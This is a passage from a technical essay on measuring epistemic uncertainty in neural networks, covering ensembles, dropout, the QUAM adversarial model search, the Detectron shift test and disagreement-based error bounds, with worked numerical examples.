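A network's parameters have no such upper limit, but its posterior has many peaks and the bell curve covers only one. Izmailov and colleagues plotted a slice of the posterior through three samples from a single Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run, and the samples appeared to lie on three separate peaks. Sampling from a Laplace approximation centred on one of those peaks would almost never produce a model from the others.

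Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network at each step, can provide samples without fitting a bell curve. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) presents a theory in which training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a Gaussian process with several layers. To get samples, the user leaves the random switching on after training and runs the same input through the network repeatedly. Each sample takes one extra pass and no extra training.

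However, all the draws are versions of one trained network, and their spread depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. If a unit adds 2 to a score and is off half the time, its contribution jumps between 0 and 2. That jump is as large after a million training examples as after a hundred, unless training changes the unit's weight.

Each network in a deep ensemble starts from different random parameters and reaches its own good fit. The user treats these fits as draws from the posterior. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much memory to store. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle on devices with little memory.

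An ensemble can reach several peaks of the posterior, while the Laplace approximation covers only one. But each member sits at the top of its peak, so the ensemble misses the variation around it. The chance that training ends at a particular peak may also differ from that peak's share of the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer therefore consider ensembles a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Yet when Izmailov and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with methods that need less computation, ensembles came closer to its predictions than standard variational inference did. Like the Laplace approximation, variational inference uses a bell curve, but it adjusts the whole curve to fit the posterior.

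Letting ensemble members share part of their training saves money but removes much of their disagreement. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured this loss in small language models. According to its fitted curve, members that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement between fully separate members. Disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four when the members shared a network trained to a late stage and then trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA.

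### Estimates from a few members

With few ensemble members, the usual estimate of mutual information is too low on average. It measures how far the sampled models are from their own average, which is closer to them than any other prediction is. On input 2, where half of the posterior predicts 0.9 and half predicts 0.1, two sampled models agree half the time, and the estimate is zero. Otherwise they disagree, and the estimate is 0.368 nats. The mean estimate is 0.184 nats, half the true value.

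Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the estimate by S/(S − 1). For two draws this factor is 2, which is exactly right on input 2. In general, the correction is approximately right when the predictions are close together.

Estimates of the expected pairwise KL divergence don't have this bias if we leave out the comparison of each member with itself. On input 2, estimates from two draws average 0.879 nats, which is the true value.

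The pairwise measure has a reputation for being slow to compute. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) says the computation grows with the square of the number of members, whereas for the entropy-based estimate it grows in proportion to that number. With 10 members, there are 90 ordered pairs to compare, against 11 entropies to compute. With 1,000 members, there are 999,000 pairs and 1,001 entropies. The paper calls this growth prohibitive for large ensembles with many classes and proposes a score based on variances that takes less computation.

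But for KL divergence, we can get the same total without going through the pairs. For M members,

Σ KL(p_i ‖ p_j) = −M × Σ H(p_i) − Σ [Σ p_i(y)] × [Σ ln p_j(y)]

The left side sums the divergences over all ordered pairs of members. For the right side, we compute each member's entropy once and, for each outcome y, multiply the sum of the members' probabilities by the sum of their log probabilities. Dividing the total by M(M − 1) gives the average over pairs of different members. For the two models on input 2, the right side is −1.300 + 4.816 = 3.516, and dividing by 2 gives 1.758 nats, as it should.

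The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of members, as it does for mutual information. This shortcut doesn't work for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which requires computing the entropy of a separate average for every pair. In either case, running the networks usually takes far more computation than comparing their outputs.

A small ensemble also limits which values the estimate can take. If five members are all certain about a yes/no question, their mutual information can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats, depending on whether zero, one or two members disagree with the rest. A smaller positive value requires at least one member to be unsure, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if four members give "yes" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.033 nats and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.065 nats.

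Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, work out which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates an ensemble can produce. They prove where the boundary lies for two outcomes and conjecture where it lies for more. When a small ensemble is very confident, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty must be lower than its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, whatever the posterior. The region of impossible combinations ends at an aleatoric uncertainty of ln 2 divided by the number of members, so adding members shrinks it.

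### Collapse and initialization noise

These problems would disappear with enough draws from the posterior. But adding members to a deep ensemble only shows more accurately what its training procedure produces. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young proves two theorems about how much that can differ from epistemic uncertainty.

The collapse theorem concerns networks that learn from many related tasks, each with its own dataset, so that they can make predictions for a new dataset without further training. In the two-region problem with noise, suppose the hidden bit varies between tasks, so that the probability of "yes" in region 1 is 0.9 in half the tasks and 0.1 in the other half. The best prediction a network can make for region 1 from region 0 data is then 0.5, the model average.

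Young's theorem assumes that the networks can represent the unique best prediction and that training makes every network converge to it from any random start. It also requires the measure of disagreement to be bounded, continuous and zero when all members agree. Under these conditions, the disagreement falls to zero for an ensemble of any size, but the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats because it depends on the problem and not on the training. An ensemble sampled from the posterior would have some members predicting 0.9 and others predicting 0.1.

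In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, the estimate fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000. The theorem's proof is short because its assumptions nearly amount to saying that all members end up with the same prediction. But those assumptions describe successful training, so better training makes the estimate worse for networks of this kind. The theorem does not cover an ordinary ensemble whose members each train once on the same dataset.

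The theorem on initialization noise is closer to that case. It assumes a linear model with more parameters than training examples, data without noise, and training by gradient descent in very small steps until the model fits the data perfectly. The starting parameters are random, with standard deviation α. Training changes the parameters only in directions that the training inputs can detect. In all other directions, each member keeps its random starting values. The variance of the members' predictions at a new input x is therefore

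α² × ‖x_⊥‖²

where x_⊥ is the part of x that is perpendicular to every training input. If the true parameters come from a bell-curve prior with standard deviation τ, the correct posterior variance is τ² × ‖x_⊥‖². The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)².

For example, each member keeps its starting weight for a corner pixel that is black in every training image. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble's variance when that pixel lights up is a hundredth of the correct value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 3, the variance is nine times the correct value. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 parameters and 20 training examples, and found a median error of 1.9%.

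In the linear case, the ensemble ranks all inputs correctly and gets only the scale wrong, because both variances contain the same factor ‖x_⊥‖². A user looking for the least reliable tenth of the predictions would find the same tenth with either variance. Young's conclusion that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is therefore too strong for this case.

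Starting each ensemble member from a draw from the prior, so that α equals τ, is a known way to correct the scale. In the linear case, the ensemble then gives exact draws from the posterior. In 2018 Osband and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks by adding a fixed, untrained random network to each member, so that the members' predictions stay different wherever the data do not correct them. Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg date to 2020, draw a separate set of parameters from the prior for each member. Training penalises the member for moving away from that set, whereas the usual penalty pulls all members towards zero.

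Young accepts this reply and presents the noise theorem as a description of what happens without these precautions, which practitioners usually skip. But the reply requires a sensible prior. With the standard prior over weights, a correctly anchored ensemble would reproduce the arbitrary reaction to bright corner pixels that made model averages inaccurate on noisy images.

Anchoring also does little to prevent collapse. In the two-region problem, the unknown fact changes from task to task, so it isn't one of the network's parameters. With enough tasks, the training data outweigh any anchor, and every member still learns to predict 0.5.

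### Larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected epistemic uncertainty to rise with network size, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, and estimated the uncertainty with ensembles of ten and with dropout. On handwritten digits, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where they had expected a peak. Accuracy did not suffer, but when they used the estimates to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, large networks trained on little data did worse than guessing.

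Bayesian theory does not quite predict what they expected, since many different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Still, the theory gives no reason for the uncertainty to vanish. The infinitely wide Bayesian networks that D'Angelo and Henning studied can remain uncertain away from the data.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests an explanation based on averaging models in groups and then comparing the groups. On input 2, the average of a random pair of models is 0.9 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 0.1 a quarter of the time. The mutual information between these averages is 0.184 nats, half of the original 0.368. The other half comes from disagreement within the pairs, which averaging hides. As the groups get larger, their averages all approach the model average and the disagreement between them goes to zero. In Kirsch's experiment with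 24 image classifiers, larger groups had lower mutual information, which was also worse at distinguishing house numbers from familiar photographs.

The hypothesis is that a wide network averages over many of its own parts, much as an ensemble averages over its members, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, Kirsch searched one wide network trained on digits for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified the digits well. These ten networks disagreed nearly as much as a separately trained ensemble. This fits the hypothesis, but the search was designed to favor subsets that differed, so some disagreement was expected. Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

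Kirsch also points to a theory of infinitely wide networks in which, under suitable conditions, every random start leads to the same trained predictions. One condition is that the untrained networks' predictions are close to zero. Otherwise, part of each random starting function remains after training, much as it does in the linear case.

Lower disagreement doesn't necessarily make the scores less useful. In Kirsch's tests on digits, wider networks had lower mutual information but were slightly better at detecting that pictures of clothes were unlike the training data. Christensen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, using both ensembles and dropout. As the networks grew, epistemic uncertainty fell to about 20% of the total, while accuracy and the detection of images from classes withheld during training both improved. Aleatoric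 uncertainty was often better than epistemic uncertainty for detecting those images. Adding ensemble members raised the epistemic share, even after a correction for small samples.

The amount of training data may explain why the largest networks failed in one study and did well in the other. Fellaji and Pennerath's large networks did badly when trained on few images, but they also detected foreign images well when trained on many. Even where a larger network ranks inputs better, its uncertainty estimates are smaller, so a threshold in nats that works for a small network will flag fewer inputs when applied to a larger one.

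Some of the fall in disagreement may be justified, because larger models also make smaller errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues examined this in language models, mostly by comparing pairs of models of similar size. They treat a model's epistemic uncertainty as the gap between its average log loss and the lowest loss any model could achieve. Combining the members' predictions removes part of this gap, and that part measures their disagreement. The rest consists of errors the members share, which comparing them cannot reveal.

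According to the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. The shared error falls faster, by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the gap, although the size of this trend depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss. After an early stage of training, more data hardly changed the disagreement. A penalty that forced ensemble members to differ increased disagreement, but mostly by making the individual members worse.

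In graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as the sensors on a road network, agreement between ensemble members looks harder to justify. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained members gave nearly the same predictions on every task. Under covariate shift their errors grew but their predictions stayed close together, and combining them improved the log loss by less than 3%. On a set of traffic measurements, a Gaussian process with much higher estimated epistemic uncertainty had a better log loss than the ensemble.

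## Searching for plausible models that disagree

Schweighofer and colleagues propose Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models (QUAM), which searches for the rare models whose predictions disagree and that random draws usually miss. It looks for models that make the integrand, divergence times posterior, large, while ensembles and dropout aim only for a high posterior.

### Importance sampling

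A deliberate search finds dissenting models far more often than their posterior weight warrants, so the estimate has to correct for this. Let q be the distribution from which we actually draw the models. The importance-sampling estimator divides each model's contribution by its probability under q:

EU(x) ≈ (1/S) × Σ d(p_ref, p_s) × p(w_s | D) / q(w_s)

If q produces a model fifty times as often as the posterior would, each appearance counts for a fiftieth as much. The estimate is therefore right on average for any q that can produce every model with a positive contribution. When q is the posterior, the ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary average.

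In the earlier example, models with 99% of the posterior agreed with the reference prediction. The other 1% had a divergence of 4.503 nats, so the integral was 0.045. Suppose we instead draw models that disagree half the time. Each of them contributes 4.503 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.090 nats and every other draw contributes zero, so the average is still 0.045. But the variance per draw falls from 0.201 to 0.002, a 99-fold reduction, so 100 draws are as accurate as 9,900 from the posterior. With ten draws, the typical error is about a third of the true value instead of three times the true value.

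The best q is proportional to the product of divergence and posterior. In the example, we would draw only dissenters, and each draw would give exactly 0.045. But to write this q down, we would have to divide the product by its integral, which is the number we are trying to find. In practice we can only try to make q peak where the product does.

Schweighofer and colleagues give a bound on the error:

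mean squared error ≤ (4/S) × E_q[(product / q)²]

Here E_q is the average over draws from q. The factor of 4 comes from a more general theorem. With independent draws from a known q, the mean squared error is at most a quarter of the bound. If the product never exceeds c times q, the mean squared error is at most 4c²/S. So q can be smaller than the product by a fixed factor, but it must not be close to zero where the product is large.

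When q is the posterior, the product divided by q equals the divergence, so c has to be an upper limit on the divergence. KL divergence has no such limit. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that approximating the posterior, as ensembles and dropout do, cannot guarantee a low error. Their argument concerns the worst case and depends on the choice of divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.693 nats, so sampling from the posterior would always satisfy the condition. Ten draws would still usually miss the models that disagree in the example, so such a guarantee is of little use when the true value is small.

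The worst error in choosing q is to miss a whole peak, and sampling too broadly is much safer. Suppose the product consists of two equal bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres three units apart, q covers only the first, and the true integral is 1. The variance per draw is then about 2,000, and it exceeds two million if the centres are four units apart. Making q twice as wide, without moving it, brings the variance in the three-unit case below 1.

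### The search for an adversarial model

QUAM centres q on adversarial models. For a fixed test input, a model is adversarial if its log posterior is within γ of the reference model's and its prediction diverges from the reference prediction by at least Λ. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input altered to make a fixed model predict wrongly. If we treat the majority and the dissenters in the example as one model each, their log posteriors differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. The dissenter therefore counts as adversarial only if γ is at least 4.6 and Λ is at most 4.5.

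Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier of cats and dogs. For a photograph of a dog, a search finds no model that fits the training photographs well but gives a very different answer. For a photograph of a lion, it finds one, because a lion has features of both animals and the training data do not determine which features the classifier should use.

The search looks for the change in parameters that moves the prediction at the test input as far as possible without lowering the log posterior by more than γ. Constrained problems like this are awkward to solve directly, so the algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty:

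1. Make a copy of the reference model and record the reference model's average loss on the training data, L_ref.
2. Adjust the copy's parameters w by gradient descent to minimise −d(p_ref, p_w) + c × [L(w) − L_ref − γ], where L(w) is the copy's average training loss.
3. Save the copy if its training loss is within the limit and its prediction diverges more than that of any copy saved so far.
4. Increase c and return to step 2.

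While c is small, the copy's prediction can move far from the reference prediction, even if the copy then fits the training data less well. As c grows, the penalty pulls the copy back towards models that fit the data. On handwritten digits, Schweighofer and colleagues started c at 6 and doubled it every 14 gradient steps.

In this form, the search kept finding similar models, which often only raised the probability of the leading class. Moving that probability from 0.9 to 0.999 gives a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats, as does moving it from 0.9 to 0.5, but it does not support a different answer. The practical version therefore runs one search per class, each trying to raise the probability of its own class at the test input. This takes ten searches per image for digits and up to a thousand for datasets with more classes. A numerical forecast needs two searches, one upwards and one downwards.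 Both start with a small random nudge to the output, because the divergence and its gradient are zero at the starting point.

### Where the practical version departs from the theory

The error bound assumes that the models are sampled from a known distribution q. In the theory, q is a mixture with one component around each adversarial model, such as a Gaussian from a Laplace approximation. In practice, Schweighofer and colleagues collect all the models that the searches pass through, treat them as if they were sampled from q, and weight each by an approximate posterior. They acknowledge that this may bias the estimate.

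The bias could be large. Suppose the dissenters in the example fit the training data as well as the majority, and have only 1% of the posterior because they occupy a much smaller part of the parameter space. A search that returns one model of each kind weights the two equally, so the estimate is 2.25 nats, fifty times the true value. Importance sampling would correct this by dividing each model's weight by q, the probability that the search finds that model, but nobody knows q for a gradient search.

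The weights also penalize training loss much less than a posterior would. QUAM uses exp(−L/T), where L is the training loss and T is a user-chosen temperature. Because the search uses the average loss per example for L, this is the likelihood of a training set with only 1/T examples. For the photograph collection ImageNet, the temperatures were between 0.05 and 0.0005, equivalent to 20 to 2,000 images, while the actual training set has about 1.28 million. At the lowest temperature, two models whose average losses differ by 0.001 nats get weights that differ by a factor of about 7, while their real likelihoods differ by a factor of e to the power of roughly 1,280. The algorithm's constraint is also looser than the definition's, because it limits the drop in log posterior per example rather than in total. The algorithm checks this limit only on small random batches of the training data.

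There may be a good reason for this leniency, since the posterior of a network trained on millions of examples, taken literally, would rule out nearly every model a short search can reach. But the leniency changes what the score means. A large network can usually learn one more example with almost any label, so with enough steps a search could find a disagreeing model for most inputs, including familiar ones. Inputs differ in how easily the search finds one, and Schweighofer and colleagues give this as one reason for using the intermediate models. I would use QUAM's output to rank inputs rather than read it as a number of nats to compare with the integral.

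### What the 2023 experiments found

The true integral can be closely approximated only for small problems. Schweighofer and colleagues used a dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, and ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a small network to get a reference map of epistemic uncertainty. QUAM's map resembled the reference most closely. The maps differed most clearly far from the boundary between the classes, where every other method's models confidently predicted the same class. The comparison was visual, using coloured maps without a numerical score.

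In a second small test, the training data were 63 points in three clusters, and the test point lay outside all of them. A network could fit the training data well and still favour a particular one of the three classes at the test point, but neither an ensemble of 50 networks nor 1,000 dropout samples included one that did. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the adversarial search both found such networks.

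The integral can't be computed on larger problems, so the remaining tests check whether the score is higher where it should be, such as on images unlike the training data. All of them use the uncertainty of a given model. For a network trained on handwritten digits, QUAM distinguished digits from pictures of clothes with an AUROC of 0.994, against 0.988 for an ensemble of ten. With handwritten letters instead of clothes, the figures were 0.937 and 0.924. The entropy of the given network's own predictions, which requires no other models, scored 0.986 on clothes and 0.888 on letters. Dropout, the Laplace approximation and a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that takes less compute all did worse than that entropy on all four datasets of unfamiliar images.

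The main test used ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects from none of these classes, selected because ordinary classifiers confidently assign them to one. ImageNet-A contains photographs of objects that belong to these classes but that ordinary classifiers confidently misclassify. Another task was to detect the given network's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

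| Task | Given network's entropy | Dropout | Ensemble of last layers | Ensemble of ten networks | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.562 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| Recognise ImageNet-A | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Find wrong answers | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

QUAM changed only the network's last layer, which has 1.3 million of its 21.5 million parameters. Retraining that layer ten times gave the worst scores in the table, probably because fitting a last layer on fixed features has a single best solution, so all ten runs end up close together. QUAM's searches started from the same features and found useful disagreement, which is good evidence that searching for it matters.

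The result for wrong answers is the most striking, since every other estimate of epistemic uncertainty did worse than the network's own entropy. But QUAM's score may partly reflect that entropy. Overturning a prediction made with probability 0.6 takes a smaller change in the parameters than overturning one made with probability 0.99, so a search will tend to succeed where the network was already unsure.

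An AUROC of 0.753 also means many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of ImageNet-O, QUAM flags about 77% of ordinary photographs and the ensemble flags 78%. For ImageNet-A, QUAM flags 47% of ordinary photographs and the ensemble only 38%. QUAM's improvement is more useful for detecting wrong answers, where it flags 38% of the correct answers, compared with 58% for the network's entropy.

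These figures probably overstate QUAM's performance somewhat. Schweighofer and colleagues tuned the learning rate and penalty schedule on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, the same datasets they used for evaluation, and tuned the temperature and number of steps separately for each task. They report that the results were fairly stable when these settings changed. But someone who doesn't know what kind of out-of-distribution images to expect has no examples to tune on, and QUAM's lead over the ensemble on ImageNet-O is only 0.044.

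### The cost of a search for every input

QUAM searches for new models for each input, whereas other methods draw their models once and reuse them. On ImageNet, this took about 45 seconds of GPU time per image, so a million images would take 12,500 GPU-hours. Still, training one more ensemble member takes more computation than running QUAM on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A. Because QUAM's total computation grows with the number of inputs, it suits a clinic with a few hundred difficult cases better than a website that continuously sorts photographs. It also works on a network that someone else trained, as long as the user has its parameters and suitable training data.

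Searching only the most probable classes takes less computation. With the same amount of computation, this version still did better than dropout on both ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A. Restricting the search to the last layer saves more, because the rest of the network processes each image only once.

Later work gives that restriction some support. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared approximations that treat the whole network as linear in its parameters with ones that do so only for the last layer. Neither their theory nor a large set of experiments showed a meaningful advantage to treating the whole network this way. However, they did not study adversarial searches, and a search in the last layer can only combine features that the network already computes. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction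 via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) proposes an ensemble of last layers that repel one another, which would avoid a new search for every input.

### Disagreement on a whole batch

Often the user has a batch of new inputs, such as the first patients from another hospital, and wants to know whether the model still works there. Finding a plausible model that disagrees is harder for a batch than for a single input, because one alternative model has to contradict the deployed one on many inputs at once while still fitting the training data. Finding such a model is therefore stronger evidence that the deployed one is unreliable.

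*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns this into a statistical test called Detectron. It trains a new classifier to predict the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new, unlabelled inputs. Disagreement on each of the N new inputs has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for N/(N + 1), less than getting one more training example right.

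Detectron then trains a second classifier to disagree on the inputs where the first one still agreed with the deployed classifier, and continues this way for up to five classifiers. The test statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one of them disagrees with the deployed classifier. To find the normal share, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times on fresh inputs from the original source. It raises an alarm if the share for the new inputs exceeds 95% of these baseline results.

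The baseline is essential because a flexible classifier can learn to disagree about anything. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained their classifiers for too long, they disagreed on nearly all inputs, and the difference in disagreement rates between familiar and new inputs disappeared. That difference was largest after about 50 small batches of training. QUAM has the same problem on single inputs but no comparable built-in baseline.

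Ginsberg and colleagues also prove that a difference in disagreement implies covariate shift, by a symmetry argument. If the new inputs come from the original source, two fresh samples are interchangeable, so neither is more likely to show the higher disagreement. Allowing for ties, the probability that the new sample shows more is at most 41% when each sample has ten inputs. A higher probability therefore means that the sources differ. But the proof requires inputs that the classifier was not trained on, and ten inputs are too few to hold any out. The practical test instead trains and measures on the same inputs, and it treats the baseline samples in exactly the same way, which keeps false alarms at about 5%.

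The table gives the share of real shifts that each method detected with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs. CIFAR-10.1 is a later set of photographs collected to resemble those in CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 consists of tissue slides from several hospitals, and the heart disease records come from several countries' health systems. A variant of Detectron compares the entropy of the classifiers' average predictions instead of counting disagreements.

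| New data | Best other method | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 33%, 52%, 74% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 35%, 56%, 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 42%, 62%, 89% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| Heart disease | 15%, 51%, 98% | 24%, 57%, 82% | 45%, 88%, 100% |

An ordinary ensemble is the most direct comparison, because this method also measures disagreement but doesn't train the models to disagree. With 50 tissue slides, disagreement within the ensemble detected the change of hospital 13% of the time, against 96% for Detectron. Detectron's advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and on the heart disease records several simpler tests caught up by 100 patients. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) also favors Detectron for samples of fewer than 100, and gives its low need for tuning as another reason to use it.

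Formally, the test checks only whether the new inputs come from the original source, so an alarm does not prove that accuracy has fallen. In the experiments, all three shifts did lower accuracy, and the deployed classifier tended to misclassify the photographs on which the classifiers disagreed first. The test also cannot detect concept shift, in which the inputs look the same as before and only labels could reveal the change. Ginsberg and colleagues add that the test may miss a harmful shift if the class of models is too limited to express the relevant disagreement.

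### From disagreement to a bound on the error

A hospital would rather know how many errors to expect from a classifier than whether its patient population has changed. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) derives an upper limit on the error from unlabelled inputs. The paper defines the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their rate of disagreement on new inputs minus their rate of disagreement on familiar ones.

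If the second classifier were the truth, disagreeing with it would be the same as being wrong. So for the deployed classifier h and the true labels y*,

error on new data = error on familiar data + discrepancy(h, y*)

Nobody knows y* on the new data, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a critic, a classifier trained to agree with h on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new ones. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as y*'s, on the grounds that the critic is trained to disagree with h on the new inputs, while y* was not chosen to.

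Suppose that h is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and that the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar inputs and 22% of new ones. The discrepancy is 20 percentage points, so the error on new data should be at most 25%, plus a margin for sampling. With n_S familiar and n_T new inputs, the margin is

√[(n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

where δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails by bad luck in sampling. For δ = 1% and 10,000 inputs of each kind, the margin is 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 new inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in the experiments, it is about 19.

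This approach replaces the average in the integral with a maximum. In the 99-to-1 example, the integral is 0.045 nats, but a search for the largest divergence returns 4.503 nats however little posterior weight the disagreeing models have. The limit on error is therefore conservative, and how conservative depends on which functions can be critics. If any function could be a critic, one would agree with h on every familiar input and disagree with it on every other, and the limit would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear critics, which take as input either the features that the network computes just before its last layer or its logits, the raw class scores from which it derives its probabilities.

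The word "almost" in the title matters because, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge, the assumption about the critic is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms. The support for the bound is therefore empirical. They tested it on 11 image collections with many kinds of shift and compared it with methods that estimate accuracy from a network's confidence. Of these methods, the table includes the one with the smallest average gap on ordinary networks. A limit is valid if the true accuracy is no lower than predicted.

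| Method | Ordinary networks: average gap | Valid | Domain-adversarial networks: average gap | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 9.4 points | 75.0% |
| Estimate from confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 8.4 points | 18.3% |

Confidence-based estimates are closer on average but usually too optimistic. Someone deciding whether to keep a system running may well find a limit that is 15 points too cautious more useful than an estimate that is 7 points off in an unknown direction.

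Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures on domain-adversarial networks. These networks are trained to make the features of familiar and new inputs hard to tell apart. But if a critic had a discrepancy of 20 points, its disagreements with h would be enough to tell the inputs apart 60% of the time. The training therefore suppresses such critics without necessarily making the network more accurate, so a lack of disagreement is no longer good evidence that the network is reliable.

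The bound also assumes that the same true labels apply to both sets of data. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) derives a version with an extra term for changes in the labels. Calculating that term requires labels for the new data, so in practice the paper sets it to zero.

Their main contribution makes the limit tighter. Where familiar and new inputs overlap, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with h, and it disagrees more than it needs to. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to tell the two sets apart, and give less weight to disagreement on new inputs that resemble familiar ones. For ordinary networks with critics on logits, this reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of valid limits fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, even though δ was still 1%, so some of the improvement evidently comes from making the limits less conservative.

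### Critics that stop short of the largest disagreement

If the critic disagrees less than it could have, the error bound looks better than it should. Neither Detectron nor the error bound can maximise disagreement directly, because a count of disagreements has no useful gradient, so each method trains with a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, fully optimising either loss can fail to produce the largest discrepancy.

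Suppose a problem has ten classes, an input is twice as common in the new data as in the familiar data, and both sets count equally. Disagreeing on this input then gains the critic more on the new data than it loses on the familiar data. But Detectron's loss favors spreading probability evenly over the nine other classes, so at the optimum the deployed classifier's class has a probability of one third and each of the others has 0.074. The critic therefore still picks the same class as the deployed classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss has the same fault over a narrower range of inputs.

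Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to the class the deployed classifier predicts. In the example, p is again one third at the optimum, but the critic can now put the other two thirds on a single class and so disagree. They give a proof that optimising this loss always produces the largest discrepancy. The example suggests that the result needs a further condition, because a critic that spreads the two thirds evenly over the other classes has the same loss and still agrees.

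The new loss still helped in experiments. It found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. In Detectron, with the heart disease records divided into five levels of severity, it raised the AUROC for detecting the shift from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with twenty. But with both losses, the error limits failed more often than the accepted rate δ when δ was small. The tests included domain-adversarial networks, which may partly explain this.

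*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) makes low disagreement a criterion for choosing the classifier. On the new inputs, the classifier's disagreement with each candidate model must be at most that candidate's error on the training data, plus a small margin. It can therefore differ a lot only from candidates that fit the training data badly. Suppose some candidate is wrong on 2% of the training data and 3% of the new data. The chosen classifier differs from it on at most about 2% of the new inputs, so it is wrong on at most about 5% of them, even though nobody knows which candidate that is. The guarantee is only as good as the best candidate, so it is weak if every model in the class fails on the new data.

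## Using the measure to decide when to abstain

A predictor makes mistakes even on inputs from the same source as its training data. Some come from chance, and others from uncertainty about which model is right. If the predictor can abstain, the inputs it should reject depend on which kind of mistake the user wants to avoid.

### Epistemic uncertainty as expected regret

Regret, the predictor's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, leaves out errors due to chance. With log loss, it is KL(p* ‖ q), where q is the prediction in use and p* is the true distribution. Nobody knows p*, but averaging over the candidates gives

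expected regret = ∫ KL(p_w ‖ q) × p(w | D) dw

The expected regret is the integral given at the start, with the truth as the first argument of the divergence. If q is the model average, the expected regret is the mutual information. If q is the prediction of a single given model, it is that model's epistemic uncertainty, with the arguments in the "pointwise risk" order.

On input 1, where both models assign each outcome a probability of one half, the regret is zero, although any guess is wrong half the time. A user who answers only where epistemic uncertainty is low will therefore answer every input like this one.

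The integral gives the expected regret, and the actual regret can be far from it. In the example with ten infection rates, the average prediction is 0.82 and the mutual information, which is its expected regret, is 0.146 nats. The actual regret is 0.025 nats if one of the nine similar rates is right and 1.238 nats if the tenth is. Mutual information also equals expected regret only if the prior is correct and the model class contains the truth, and the treatment example with the missing gene did not meet these conditions.

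### What happens to the rejected inputs

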